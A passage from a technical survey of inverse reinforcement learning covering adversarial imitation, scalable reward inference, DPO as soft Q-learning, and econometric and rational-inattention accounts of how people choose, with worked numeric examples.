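Exact matching also fails with limited data. In a large environment, the recorded demonstrations leave out most state–action pairs, and a policy that matched the demonstrations exactly could never visit those pairs. Restricting the cost to a few features avoids this, but if the features are badly chosen, the policy may not resemble the demonstrator's.

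Ho and Ermon's regulariser is a compromise. It allows any cost function that is negative everywhere, and its penalty is an average over the demonstrator's data:

ψ(c) = E_E[−c − log(1 − e^c)]

Substituting this into the formula for ψ* cancels the demonstrator's expected cost. If D = e^c, which lies between 0 and 1, what remains is

max_D (E_π[log D] + E_E[log(1 − D)])

This is the score of a classifier that gives the probability D that a state–action pair came from the imitator. If the imitator in the gambling example tosses a fair coin, the best classifier labels safe choices as the demonstrator's and gambles as the imitator's, and is right 61.6% of the time. When the imitator plays safe 73.1% of the time, the classifier can do no better than guess. Up to a constant, the best classifier's score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. This divergence is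 zero only when the two occupancy measures are equal, so the imitator can in principle match the demonstrator exactly without a list of features.

Ho and Ermon compared this regulariser with the two based on limited sets of features in nine simulated control tasks, giving each method the same demonstrations and amount of practice. The feature-based methods did well on classic tasks such as balancing a pole, but did worse than choosing actions at random on a four-legged robot. With the new regulariser, the policy almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder tasks, and it equalled the expert on a simulated humanoid with every dataset size they tried.

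These results show little about the value of entropy, because Ho and Ermon set its weight to zero in every task but one. Without entropy, a perfect imitator also leaves the observer with no information about the reward. The best classifier then outputs ½ for every state and action, so the inferred cost is the same everywhere, the degenerate solution Ng and Russell had warned about.

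## Computing the gradient when the environment is too large to solve

The observer computes the gradient by comparing the demonstrator's features with those of the soft policy, which must be recomputed whenever the weights change. At γ = 0.99, soft value iteration takes about 690 sweeps over every state and action to reduce its error a thousandfold, so 1,000 gradient steps take about 690,000 sweeps. This is quick on a four-by-four grid, slow on a road network, and impossible for a robot whose transition probabilities are unknown.

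Researchers have shortened the planning problem, sampled from it, solved it only partly at each step, or rewritten the likelihood so that no planning is needed. Several of these shortcuts are exact only when every action has a deterministic outcome.

### Planning a few steps ahead on Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) uses a road network of 200 million states, where each destination is a separate planning problem. A given turn always leads to the same road, so the path model that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues fitted to taxi routes in 2008 is exact for this network.

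The method first uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the value of the best route from each road segment to the destination. It then applies the soft Bellman equations for H rounds, so the modelled driver chooses at random for H steps and follows the best route after that. An infinite H gives maximum entropy IRL. H = 1 gives Boltzmann choice on optimal values, in which the driver chooses the current action at random but values it as if all later actions will be optimal. H = 0 gives maximum margin planning. Training with H = 10 produced the most accurate routes and was 70% faster than training with an infinite H.

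A finite horizon also keeps the sum over routes finite. Without one, the sum is infinite if the penalties for driving are too small, because the number of routes of a given length grows faster with length than the weight of each one shrinks. Barnes and colleagues saw large jumps in the training loss near the point where the sum becomes infinite, and had to choose starting weights and step sizes carefully.

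Rawat and Rust cite a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality. This is the relative increase in the share of recommended routes that exactly matched the route the traveller took. For driving worldwide, that share rose from 42.8% with a hand-tuned baseline to 49.6%. The 24% figure is for mopeds and scooters, for which there were no worldwide data.

In nine test cities, the choice of reward mattered more than the choice of planner. The hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7% of driving routes in those cities.

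| Planner | Linear reward | Neural network plus one weight per road segment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin (H = 0) | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Boltzmann on optimal values (H = 1) | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy (infinite H) | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Best finite horizon | 45.5% | 50.3% |

Some of the weights on single road segments compensate for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large reward for using the road. Such corrections help with recommending routes, but they also mean that the weights don't purely reflect what drivers want.

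### Estimating the sum over paths from samples

A robot arm has too many possible paths for any exact method, and its dynamics are usually unknown. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, therefore estimate the planning term from samples. They use the path model, in which a path τ with total cost c(τ) has probability exp(−c(τ))/Z. Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−c) over all paths. The log-likelihood of a demonstration is −c(τ) − log Z, and only Z is hard to compute. If a sampler draws M paths with known probabilities q(τ), then

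Z ≈ (1/M) · Σⱼ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

Dividing by q corrects for the sampler drawing some paths more often than others. The gradient is again a difference between two averages, one over the demonstrations and one over the samples, with each sample weighted by its term in this sum.

Some earlier methods did not divide by q, and Finn and colleagues show that this makes the estimate inconsistent. Suppose we replace the gamble in the running example with a sure payoff of 0, so that outcomes are certain, and the sampler follows the soft policy for the current θ. Without the division, the preference for the payoff of 1 counts twice, once in how often the sampler chooses it and once in its weight. The predictions then match the demonstrator at θ = 0.5, half the true value, no matter how many samples the observer draws.

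The number of paths needed to estimate Z also depends on the sampler. If the demonstrator makes 20 such choices in a row and the sampler tosses a coin for each, an observer needs about 4,700 paths for a standard error of 10%. With 100 choices, the observer needs about 25 billion. The ideal sampler draws each path with probability exp(−c)/Z, which makes all the terms equal, so one path is enough. But this sampler is the soft policy itself, which the observer was trying to avoid computing.

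Guided cost learning approaches it gradually. A reinforcement learning step improves the sampler under the current cost, and the new paths help re-estimate Z and update the cost. The paths come from running the robot, so the observer does not need to know the dynamics in advance. Finn and colleagues used human demonstrations to teach a real robot to place a dish gently in a rack, with a neural network as the cost. With small batches, they had to include the demonstrations among the samples. Otherwise the network could keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations without raising the estimate of Z, so the likelihood had no maximum. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on this way of estimating Z.

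Guided cost learning uses the path model, so it is biased towards lucky outcomes when chance affects what happens. This bias should be small for a precise robot arm.

### A classifier with the policy built in

A perfect imitator leaves Ho and Ermon's classifier with no information about the reward. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) recasts guided cost learning as a similar contest between a sampler and a classifier, but builds the sampler's own probabilities into the classifier. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that this worked very poorly on whole paths because the estimates varied too much. Their classifier judges single steps, and gives the probability that a step came from the demonstrator as

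D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

Here π is the imitator's known policy, and only f is learned. When the imitator matches the demonstrator, the best classifier still outputs ½ everywhere, but this now requires f(s,a) = log π(a|s). In the gambling example, f is −0.313 for the safe action and −1.313 for the gamble. The difference of 1 equals the true difference in expected reward.

As a reward, log π mostly encourages copying the demonstrator, which may be the wrong thing to do in a changed environment. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g that depends only on the state and a shaping term h:

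f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γ · h(s′) − h(s)

If the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and the states are sufficiently connected, then g equals the true reward up to a constant and h equals the soft value up to a constant.

The original gamble shows what goes wrong when outcomes are uncertain. The imitator's probability of gambling does not depend on how the coin lands, so f must be −1.313 after either a win or a loss. So h and g must each be the same in both payoff states. The inferred rewards for winning 2 and losing 2 are therefore equal, and both are 1 less than the reward for the safe payoff. For a fair coin, the average of the two inferred rewards is right, and so are the predictions. If the coin instead won 90% of the time, the demonstrator would play safe only 35% of the time, but an observer using the inferred reward would still predict 73.1%.

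Fu and colleagues found that their method did as well as Ho and Ermon's at plain imitation and much better when the environment was changed after learning. Zeng and colleagues left Fu's method out of their imitation results because it performed poorly even after considerable tuning.

### One policy step for each reward step

A small change in θ changes the soft policy only slightly, so solving the planning problem from scratch each time repeats most of the work. Zeng and colleagues instead improve the previous policy once, by computing its soft Q-values under the current reward and making the new policy proportional to exp(Q). They then take one recorded path and one path from the new policy, and move θ by a small multiple of the difference between their features.

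The policy is always slightly out of date, which biases the gradient. If eₖ is the largest error in the soft Q-values at round k, then

eₖ ≤ γ · eₖ₋₁ + 2L · ‖θₖ − θₖ₋₁‖

where L measures how strongly the soft Q-values depend on θ. If θ moves by at most d each round, the error settles at or below 2Ld/(1 − γ), which is 200 · L · d at γ = 0.99. The observer can therefore make the bias as small as they like by taking smaller steps, but smaller steps also slow the search.

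The best compromise over K rounds is a step size proportional to 1/√K. The policy's average error and the average squared gradient then both shrink in proportion to 1/√K. Halving the average squared gradient takes four times as many rounds, and halving the typical gradient takes 16 times as many.

The guarantee requires that, under any policy, the agent can get from every state to every other and settles into a stable long-run pattern. A ship that stays in port once it arrives breaks this condition unless the simulation sends it out again. The reward must also vary smoothly with its weights, and the soft Q-values of the current policy must be exact. In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues approximated those values with a few steps of soft actor-critic, which the theorem does not cover. The observer must also be able to try out policies in the environment, so old records alone, such as records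 of medical decisions, are not enough.

Given one demonstration for each of five simulated robots, the method reached 79% to 101% of the expert's score. A harder test was to learn a reward on a four-legged robot and use it to train a disabled version. The disabled robot scored 188 with the learned reward, compared with 320 with the true reward and 130 with the reward from Fu and colleagues' method.

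### Searching over soft values instead of rewards

The soft Bellman equations can also be solved for the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′), where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Any table of numbers Q is the soft Q-function of the reward that this formula gives. An observer can therefore search over Q and compute the soft policy, exp(Q − V), without planning. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) proved in *IQ-Learn* that each Q corresponds to exactly one reward when the dynamics are fixed. With a suitable penalty on the reward, the objective is also concave in Q and has a single maximum.

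The penalty does more work than it might seem to. Written in terms of Q, the log-likelihood is the average discounted sum of Q − V, or log π, over the demonstrator's choices, and it no longer contains the transition probabilities. Maximising it is behavioural cloning, which means training a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. The classifier cannot choose among the many rewards that explain the same policy, so the penalty has to. For an observer who has only recordings, one of Garg and colleagues' versions is

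maximise E_E[Q(s,a) − V(s)] − (1/4c) · E_E[(Q(s,a) − γ · Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′))²]

where E_E averages over the demonstrator's discounted visits, and a smaller c penalises large rewards more heavily. The dynamics enter only through the second term.

This term is also where sampled data cause trouble. A recording contains one next state for each action, whereas the formula needs the average over all of them. Using the recorded state inside the square gives

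E[(Q − γ · V(s′))²] = (Q − γ · E[V(s′)])² + γ² · Var[V(s′)]

The gamble has a soft Q of 0 and leads to a soft value of 2 or −2. Its immediate reward is 0, so the penalty should be 0, but the sampled version is 4 every time, and more data would not reduce it. The search lowers this penalty by moving the values of winning and losing closer together, which makes the difference between them too small. Two independent tosses from the same state would solve the problem, because the product of the two differences has the right average, but a recording contains only one toss. Statisticians call this the double sampling problem, and it does not arise when outcomes are certain.

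IQ-Learn imitated experts very well. From one demonstration, it scored 5,227 on a simulated humanoid, against 5,313 for the expert and 233 for Ho and Ermon's method. Part of its lead over Ho and Ermon's method probably reflects the training setup, since that method scored 3,016 when Zeng and colleagues gave every method the same reinforcement learning algorithm. On a hopping robot, IQ-Learn's inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. But Garg and colleagues acknowledge that these rewards depend on the environment's dynamics. On the disabled robot, they led to a score of −1.

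### Classification first, then regression

Since the likelihood determines only a policy, an observer can first fit the policy π with a classifier and then work out the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the fact that log π is a reward that explains the behaviour. The exponentials of this reward sum to 1 over actions in every state, so all soft values are 0 and the soft policy is π.

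To get a more meaningful reward, the observer has to add some outside knowledge, such as that doing nothing has a reward of 0. More generally, they specify the average reward g(s) in each state under some reference policy μ. The reward then follows from

q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · Σₐ′ μ(a′|s′) · q(s′,a′)

r(s,a) = q(s,a) − Σₐ′ μ(a′|s) · q(s,a′) + g(s)

The first line is the ordinary Bellman equation for a fixed policy. It has no maximum or log-sum-exp, and it can be solved by repeated regressions on recorded transitions. Each regression's target is computed from the previous round's q, so the target's variance does not depend on the function being fitted and does not bias the fit. In the gambling example, an observer who knows that the gamble is worth 0 on average gets −0.313 + 1.313 = 1 for the safe action.

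Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, fit the classifier and the Bellman equation together. They assume that the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action, is already known. Their objective adds the squared error in the Bellman equation for that action to the classifier's loss, and removes the double-sampling bias with an extra regression. A function ζ(s,a) learns to predict V(s′), and the corrected error is

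(r(s,a) + γ · V(s′) − Q(s,a))² − γ² · (V(s′) − ζ(s,a))²

For the gamble, ζ is 0 and both squares are 4, so the error is 0, as it should be. The reward of every other action is then Q − γ · ζ. Kang and colleagues prove that the search reaches the global optimum even with neural networks, if the networks are wide enough and meet some technical conditions. They tested the method in simulations of a standard econometrics problem, deciding when to replace a bus engine, and it matched or beat the alternatives. The simulations included versions with very many states.

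Neither approach needs a simulator, but both are sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities of rare actions. If a classifier estimates an action's probability as 2% when it is really 1%, log π is wrong by 0.69, the same error as estimating 100% when the true probability is 50%. Ordinary confidence intervals also ignore a flexible classifier's errors. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) adds a correction that makes the estimates much less sensitive to small errors in the policy and the transition probabilities, which gives valid intervals in large samples. The method assumes that every action has at least some minimum probability and that the discount factor is known.

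Comparing the values of two policies doesn't require recovering the true reward. van der Laan and colleagues show that the difference in value is the same with log π as the reward, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. In the gambling example, always playing safe beats always gambling by 1 under either reward. The values themselves differ, since always playing safe is worth −0.313 under log π and 1 under the true reward.

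### The same identity in language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the outcome is certain because the token is added to the text. Developers often train these models on human preferences by fitting a reward to people's choices between pairs of answers, then using reinforcement learning to raise that reward while staying close to a reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward and the reinforcement learning.

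Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive DPO from the soft Bellman equations. The entropy bonus becomes a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference model π_ref, so the best policy is

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

With a uniform π_ref, this is the usual soft policy apart from a constant. Solving for the reward and adding it up over a whole answer makes the intermediate soft values cancel:

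Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) = V(s₀) + α · Σₜ log [π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)]

The soft value V(s₀) is still hard to compute, but it is the same for two answers to the same prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference in reward, so V(s₀) cancels. This leaves a classification problem that developers can solve by adjusting the language model directly. Suppose α is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another. The implied rewards then differ by 0.1 · log 4 = 0.139, so under the Bradley–Terry model people prefer the first answer 53.5% of the time.

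The formula gives a reward for any language model, trained or not, just as log π is a reward for any policy. The part of this reward assigned to a single token also includes the change in soft value from one state to the next, so it is a shaped reward. Even for whole answers, only differences in reward are informative. The log-ratio averaged over answers written by the reference model is minus a KL divergence, so it falls below 0 as training moves the model away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues observed implied rewards declining during training for reasons of this kind. The implied reward of a preferred answer can fall even while the difference between it and the rejected answer's reward grows.

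Training such a reward may do little to raise its value for a good new answer that uses different words. According to the analysis in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), training on one answer changes the implied reward of another partly through terms that compare the two token by token.

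## The same equations from hidden tastes and from costly attention

Two other accounts of how people choose also lead to the soft Bellman equations. In one, the demonstrator always takes the best option but has reasons that the observer cannot see. In the other, the demonstrator doesn't examine the options closely, because doing so takes effort. Both can fit the same observed choices as the entropy principle, but they differ on whether a person who gambles has made a mistake.

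### A strict maximiser with hidden tastes

Econometricians call the first kind of model dynamic discrete choice. John Rust developed it in 1987 to study when a bus company replaces its engines, extending Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of single choices. Each action a carries an extra reward ε(a) that the demonstrator sees before acting but the observer never sees. For example, the demonstrator might want some excitement today, or the safe button might be further away. The demonstrator takes the action with the highest total, so their behaviour is random only to the observer.

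Rust assumed that these extra rewards follow a Gumbel distribution, for which

P(G ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−(x − m)))

The distribution has location m, and its mean is m plus Euler's constant (about 0.577). Two facts about maxima make it useful, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves both in full.

Take independent Gumbel variables with locations m₁ to mₙ. The probability that all of them are at most x is the product of the separate probabilities, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

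P(max ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x) · Σᵢ exp(mᵢ)) = exp(−exp(−(x − M))), where M = log Σᵢ exp(mᵢ)

So the maximum is also a Gumbel variable, and its location is the log-sum-exp of the others.

The other fact concerns which option wins. The density for option k winning with a total of x is its own density at x times the probability that all the others are lower:

exp(mₖ) · exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x) · Σᵢ exp(mᵢ))

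Only the factor exp(mₖ) depends on k. The probability that option k wins is therefore exp(mₖ)/Σᵢ exp(mᵢ), and the winning total has the same distribution whichever option wins.

Suppose the Gumbel shocks have mean zero, so the total for action a has mean Q(s,a). The chooser doesn't know future shocks, so they value each next state s′ at V(s′), its average value over those shocks. By the first fact, V(s) is the log-sum-exp of the Q-values at s, and by the second, the probability of action a is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Together with Bellman's usual equation for Q, these are the soft Bellman equations. Multiplying every shock by α gives the version with temperature α.

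If the shocks have the standard location parameter of zero instead, each choice is worth another 0.577 on average. With γ = 0.95, this adds about 11 to every Q-value in an endless task without changing the policy. But in a task that can end early, the constant would reward a ship for staying at sea, so the observer should centre the shocks at mean zero.

In the running example, the demonstrator gambles whenever the gamble's shock exceeds the safe action's by more than 1, which happens 26.9% of the time. The gamble's shock averages 1.313 when they gamble, and the safe action's shock averages 0.313 when they play safe. In both cases, reward plus shock averages 1.313, which is the soft value. Over all choices, the shock of the chosen action averages 0.582, which equals the entropy of the policy.

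This holds in general, because the average shock of a chosen action is −log π(a|s). Rawat and Rust therefore interpret the entropy term as the expected value of rewards that the chooser sees but the observer does not. They find it unclear why people would care about the entropy of their own policy, but it is easy to believe that people have tastes nobody recorded.

The same fact saves computation. An observer who has estimated the demonstrator's policy from data knows the average hidden reward of each action, so they can evaluate that policy by solving linear equations. They can then fit the reward, compute an improved policy and repeat. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) reports that this usually takes fewer than ten rounds. It gives the same answer as full planning at every gradient step would, if the first estimate of the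 policy is close enough.

### Why the match is not exact

Rust's algorithm solves the soft Bellman equations for each trial reward and looks for the reward with the highest likelihood. Sanghvi and colleagues showed that when the reward is linear in the features, Rust's algorithm follows the same gradient as maximum causal entropy IRL. Kang and colleagues note that the inferred rewards are identical, and Kang concludes that no record of states, actions and next states can distinguish the two models. Rawat and Rust call the models "nearly isomorphic".

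Maximum causal entropy IRL can discount later choices in its likelihood, whereas econometricians usually don't. Both methods find the same policy given unlimited data from a demonstrator who fits the model, but they can produce different weights if the data is limited or the demonstrator doesn't fit.

The equivalence also depends on several assumptions about the shocks, each of which may be false.

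- **The shocks add to the reward.** If the demonstrator's love of money varied from day to day but always stayed positive, and nothing else varied, they would never gamble.
- **They are independent across actions and follow a Gumbel distribution.** Normal shocks with the same variance would make the demonstrator play safe 70.9% of the time instead of 73.1%, so the shape barely matters here. But they give no simple formula for V.
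- **They are independent over time.** The soft policy gambles twice in a row in 7% of pairs of choices. If each person's tastes were permanent, 27% of people would gamble both times and the rest never would.
- **They do not help to predict what happens next.** A demonstrator with a reliable tip about the coin would gamble when it was going to land well, and their gambles would win more than half the time.

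An observer can test the last two against the records. The Gumbel distribution is mostly a convenience. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay (2015) remark that nobody has a clear economic or psychological reason why hidden tastes should follow it, and they offer a different explanation for the same choice probabilities.

### The price of thinking

Ortega and Braun (2012) argue in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* that choosing well has a cost. They give the example of an antelope that would be eaten before it finished considering every escape route. They require the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities to depend only on the probability p of what remains, to add up over successive steps, and to be higher for less probable results. The cost must then be a multiple of −log p.

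A chooser who starts from a default policy q and moves to a policy π then pays α · KL(π‖q), where α is the price of a unit of information. The best policy for a single choice is

π(a) = q(a) · exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ_b q(b) · exp(Q(b)/α)

This formula describes a language model trained to stay close to a reference model. When thinking takes no effort, the chooser always takes the best option, and when it takes a great deal of effort, they keep to the default.

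Ortega and Braun point out that the formula has two readings. It gives the most random distribution with a given expected gain, which is a principle for estimation. It also gives the highest expected gain for a limited departure from the default, which describes someone with limited resources. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell which reading applies.

If the default is a fair coin and α is 1, the demonstrator plays safe 73.1% of the time, as before. Their average reward is 0.731, and subtracting a penalty of 0.111 for thinking leaves 0.620. Always playing safe would raise the reward to 1 but the penalty to 0.693, leaving 0.307, so this demonstrator does better by gambling occasionally.

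Any other default changes the inferred reward. Suppose the demonstrator's default is to gamble 80% of the time. If they play safe 73.1% of the time, θ must be 2.39, because they have to care more about money to overcome that default. If their default is instead to play safe 90% of the time, the same behaviour gives θ = −1.20, which means they would rather lose money. An observer who fits the ordinary soft policy gets θ = 1 in both cases.

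### Where the default comes from

Matějka and McKay derive the default that Ortega and Braun take as given, using an approach called rational inattention. The chooser is unsure what each option is worth and can gather any information about it before acting, but doing so lowers their payoff in proportion to how much the information is expected to reduce the entropy of their beliefs. This reduction is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions they would need to ask to get the information.

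The running example needs a small change here, since a demonstrator who already knows that the safe action is better has nothing to learn. Suppose the two actions are unmarked buttons, one safe and the other the gamble, and both arrangements are equally likely. The demonstrator can spend effort to find out which button is which, but cannot find out how the coin will land.

Buying two different pieces of information that lead to the same action is a waste, so the best plan has one message for each action, in effect "press left" or "press right". The cost of information is then α times the average KL divergence from the policy in each state to the chooser's average policy over all states. For any fixed policy, the average divergence to a default q is smallest when q is that average policy. The chooser's problem is therefore to choose π and q together to maximise

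E_s[Σₐ π(a|s) · Q(s,a) − α · KL(π(·|s) ‖ q)]

For a fixed q, the solution is Ortega and Braun's weighted softmax. The best q is the chooser's own average behaviour. Options that seem good before any investigation get a larger weight, and some options may get a weight of zero, whereas the ordinary soft policy gives every option a positive probability. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) describes the options with positive weight as a consideration set.

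If all the options look alike beforehand, the weights are equal and the formula reduces to the ordinary softmax. With α = 1, the demonstrator finds the safe button 73.1% of the time, and the information penalty is again 0.111.

Now suppose the demonstrator knows that the safe button is on the left 60% of the time. They still press the safe button 73.1% of the time overall, but they press it 87% of the time when it is on the left and only 52% when it is on the right. They press left 72% of the time on average, and this becomes their default.

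An observer who knows which button is which can match these figures exactly without mentioning attention by adding one feature for pressing left, with a weight of 0.93. In the hidden-tastes model, this weight would mean that the demonstrator likes the left button.

### The same fit but different predictions

The two explanations lead to different predictions when the situation changes. If the safe button were on the left 75% of the time, an inattentive demonstrator would always press left without checking, because 75% confidence is already more than they would make the effort to reach. An observer who believed the demonstrator had a fixed taste for the left button would still predict that they press right 52% of the time when the safe button is on the right.

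This is a central concern for economists. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls economics an "inference culture", whose defining challenge is to distinguish the true model from others that fit the data equally well. An engineer who only wants a robot to copy an expert in the same environment can ignore the difference.

Steiner, Stewart and Matějka (2016), in *Rational Inattention Dynamics*, extended the attention model to sequences of choices. They showed that the problem has the same solution as one in which the chooser sees the state but is penalized for departing from a default rule. This rule can depend on past actions and free information, but not directly on the state. The result is Rust's model with log q added to the reward of each action, where q is the action's probability under the default rule. Rawat and Rust describe rational inattention as a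 one-shot model whose sequential version would need the chooser's changing beliefs as part of the state, but the equivalence avoids that requirement.

An action that the chooser rarely takes therefore seems to carry an extra penalty of −log q, which an observer who fits the standard model will mistake for part of the reward. Rust estimated the cost of replacing a bus engine and used it to predict demand at other engine prices. Steiner and colleagues argue that if attention is costly, his method understates how much demand falls when the price rises. A higher price discourages the company from replacing engines and from checking whether they need replacing, so replacement becomes rarer and its apparent penalty grows.

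They make a similar point about a well-known study of internal migration, which found surprisingly large moving costs. Some of these costs may reflect the effort of learning about wages elsewhere. If so, a moving subsidy would have a larger effect than the study predicted, because it would also give people a reason to find out about those wages.

Inattention can resemble a preference for keeping things as they are. In one of their examples, a person makes two choices in a row and wants each to match a hidden state, which may change in between. If the chance of a change is less than about 16%, the person investigates only before the first choice and then repeats it. An observer who saw that the state had changed but the choice had not might infer that the person dislikes switching.

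Some behaviour does rule out hidden tastes. In any random utility model, the economists' name for a model with hidden rewards like Rust's, adding an option can never make an existing option more likely to be chosen. Matějka and McKay show that it can when attention is costly. Suppose a chooser with α = 1 can take a sure 0.65 or an option that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. Finding out which it pays isn't worth the effort, so they always take the sure payoff. Then a third option appears that pays −3 when the second pays 1 and +3 when the second pays 0. Investigating is now worthwhile, and the chooser takes the second option 52% of the time.

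### Whether the gamble was a mistake

An assistant that acts for the demonstrator has to decide what to do about the 27% of occasions when the demonstrator gambles. The entropy principle doesn't help, because it predicts the gambles without explaining them.

A third explanation is that the demonstrator misjudges what the options are worth. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) studies people who misjudge the value of each option by a random error and choose the one that seems best. With Gumbel errors, their choice probabilities are the same as in the hidden-tastes model, but the errors, unlike taste shocks, don't make anyone better off.

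| Reason for gambling | Average value of the demonstrator's own choices | Average value if an assistant always plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tastes | 1.313 | 1 |
| Costly attention | 0.620 | 1 |
| Misjudged values | 0.731 | 1 |

If the demonstrator has hidden tastes, none of their gambles is a mistake, and an assistant that always chooses the safe action makes them worse off. When they would have gambled, the safe action is worth 0.148 to them on average and the gamble 1.313, so they lose about 1.17 on average each time the assistant prevents a gamble.

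If attention takes effort, the gambles are mistakes, but the demonstrator was right not to spend the effort needed to avoid them. An assistant that can identify the safe button with little effort should do so. This is worth 0.380 per choice, of which 0.269 comes from better choices and 0.111 from the effort saved.

Each shock may be partly a real taste and partly error. If a fraction f of each shock is taste, the demonstrator's own choices are worth 0.731 + 0.582 · f on average, so always playing safe is better only if f is below 46%. The choice probabilities are the same for every f, so the assistant could not learn from more records of the same kind whether f is above or below 46%.

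*Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) likewise warns that inferring preferences directly from choices can give the wrong answer when people are not fully rational. But it also shows that, in its model of choices between two options, price changes are enough to work out people's welfare from ordinary, noisy choices if the analyst knows what kind of limited rationality people have.

Labelling the buttons in the running example would help tell the explanations apart. A demonstrator who gambled only because checking took effort would stop, while one with hidden tastes would still gamble 27% of the time. Doubling all the payoffs would not help, because the demonstrator would play safe 88.1% of the time under every explanation in the table.

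Labelling is also safer than overriding the demonstrator. With costly attention, labelling gives them a value of 1, the same as always choosing the safe option for them. With hidden tastes, it leaves them with 1.313. If they misjudge values for a reason other than missing information, labels might not help, and the assistant would have to decide whether to intervene further.

A real person might still gamble after the buttons were labelled, but less often. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) allows for this by including both taste shocks and a cost of information. The person in this model picks the option that is better for them, tastes included, when information is free, but may choose while still partly uncertain when it is costly.

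The assistant should be careful about judging its help by the person's accuracy. Steiner and colleagues found that free information can make people's actions less accurate, because they expect more of it later and gather less themselves. They are still better off, because the attention they save is worth more than what they lose through worse choices.

An assistant can also change which options people come across. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) models people for whom telling options apart takes attention, so they drift towards characteristics that are common around them and sometimes end up with an inferior option they never deliberately chose. Engh shows that a designer can make them better off by exposing them to more of what they already tend to choose, without estimating their utility. The designer still has to assume that inattention, not taste,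 explains the drift.

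## What the model assumes about how people choose

An observer who fits the soft policy assumes that the demonstrator's choices follow a specific pattern, which is derived from the soft Bellman equations. The assumption is the same whether the demonstrator's randomness comes from hidden tastes, limited attention or error.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that this kind of model is useful in practice, but argues that random noise around good choices cannot account for all the ways people fall short of them. Simple changes to the model can account for some of these shortfalls, but for others an observer needs a different kind of data.

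### One temperature for every decision

The soft policy is exp((Q − V)/α), so dividing the probabilities of two actions removes V:

π(a|s)/π(b|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))/α)

The model assumes that the probability of choosing one action over another depends only on the difference in their values, and that α is the same in every state. A demonstrator who picks a payoff of 1 over a payoff of 0 in 73.1% of choices would therefore pick 101 over 100 equally often. They would also make as many mistakes on an easy choice as on a confusing one with the same difference in value.

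Suppose the demonstrator plays safe 95% of the time when the buttons have clear labels and 55% of the time when the labels are hard to read. An observer who fits the two situations separately, with α fixed at 1, gets θ = 2.94 for the first and θ = 0.20 for the second, which would mean that people value money nearly fifteen times as much when the labels are clear. Fitting a single θ to equal numbers of choices from both situations gives θ = 1.10, which predicts 75% safe choices in each, too few for the clear labels and too many for the hard-to-read ones.

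*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant with a function of the state, β(s), where β is the inverse of the temperature. Choice probabilities depend only on β multiplied by a difference in value, so if β can vary freely across states, the observer can no longer tell a careless choice from one with low stakes. Telling them apart requires a constraint on the reward across states, such as a short list of shared features.

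Attention also varies between features. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe someone teaching a robot to carry a knife through a cluttered kitchen. The teacher may steer well clear of the hot stove but fail to keep the knife away from every person. They therefore give each feature l its own rationality value βₗ, so that an option's value becomes Σ βₗ · wₗ · φₗ. The same problem is worse here because the data determine only the product βₗ · wₗ, so a feature the teacher neglected looks just like one the teacher does not care about.

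Their robot addresses this by asking the teacher to compare movements. It first uses the demonstrations to identify which features the teacher handled inconsistently. Then it shows the teacher pairs of movements that differ on those features and explains which features to look at. In simulation, starting from this diagnosis beat standard preference learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with human users, the diagnosis and the explanations each significantly improved the recovered reward. The improvement from the explanations is some evidence that people's attention is uneven and that a robot can redirect it.

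In preference learning for language models, developers usually fix one β for all annotators and all comparisons. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set it separately for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias produced the annotator's choice, and then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (c − D)))

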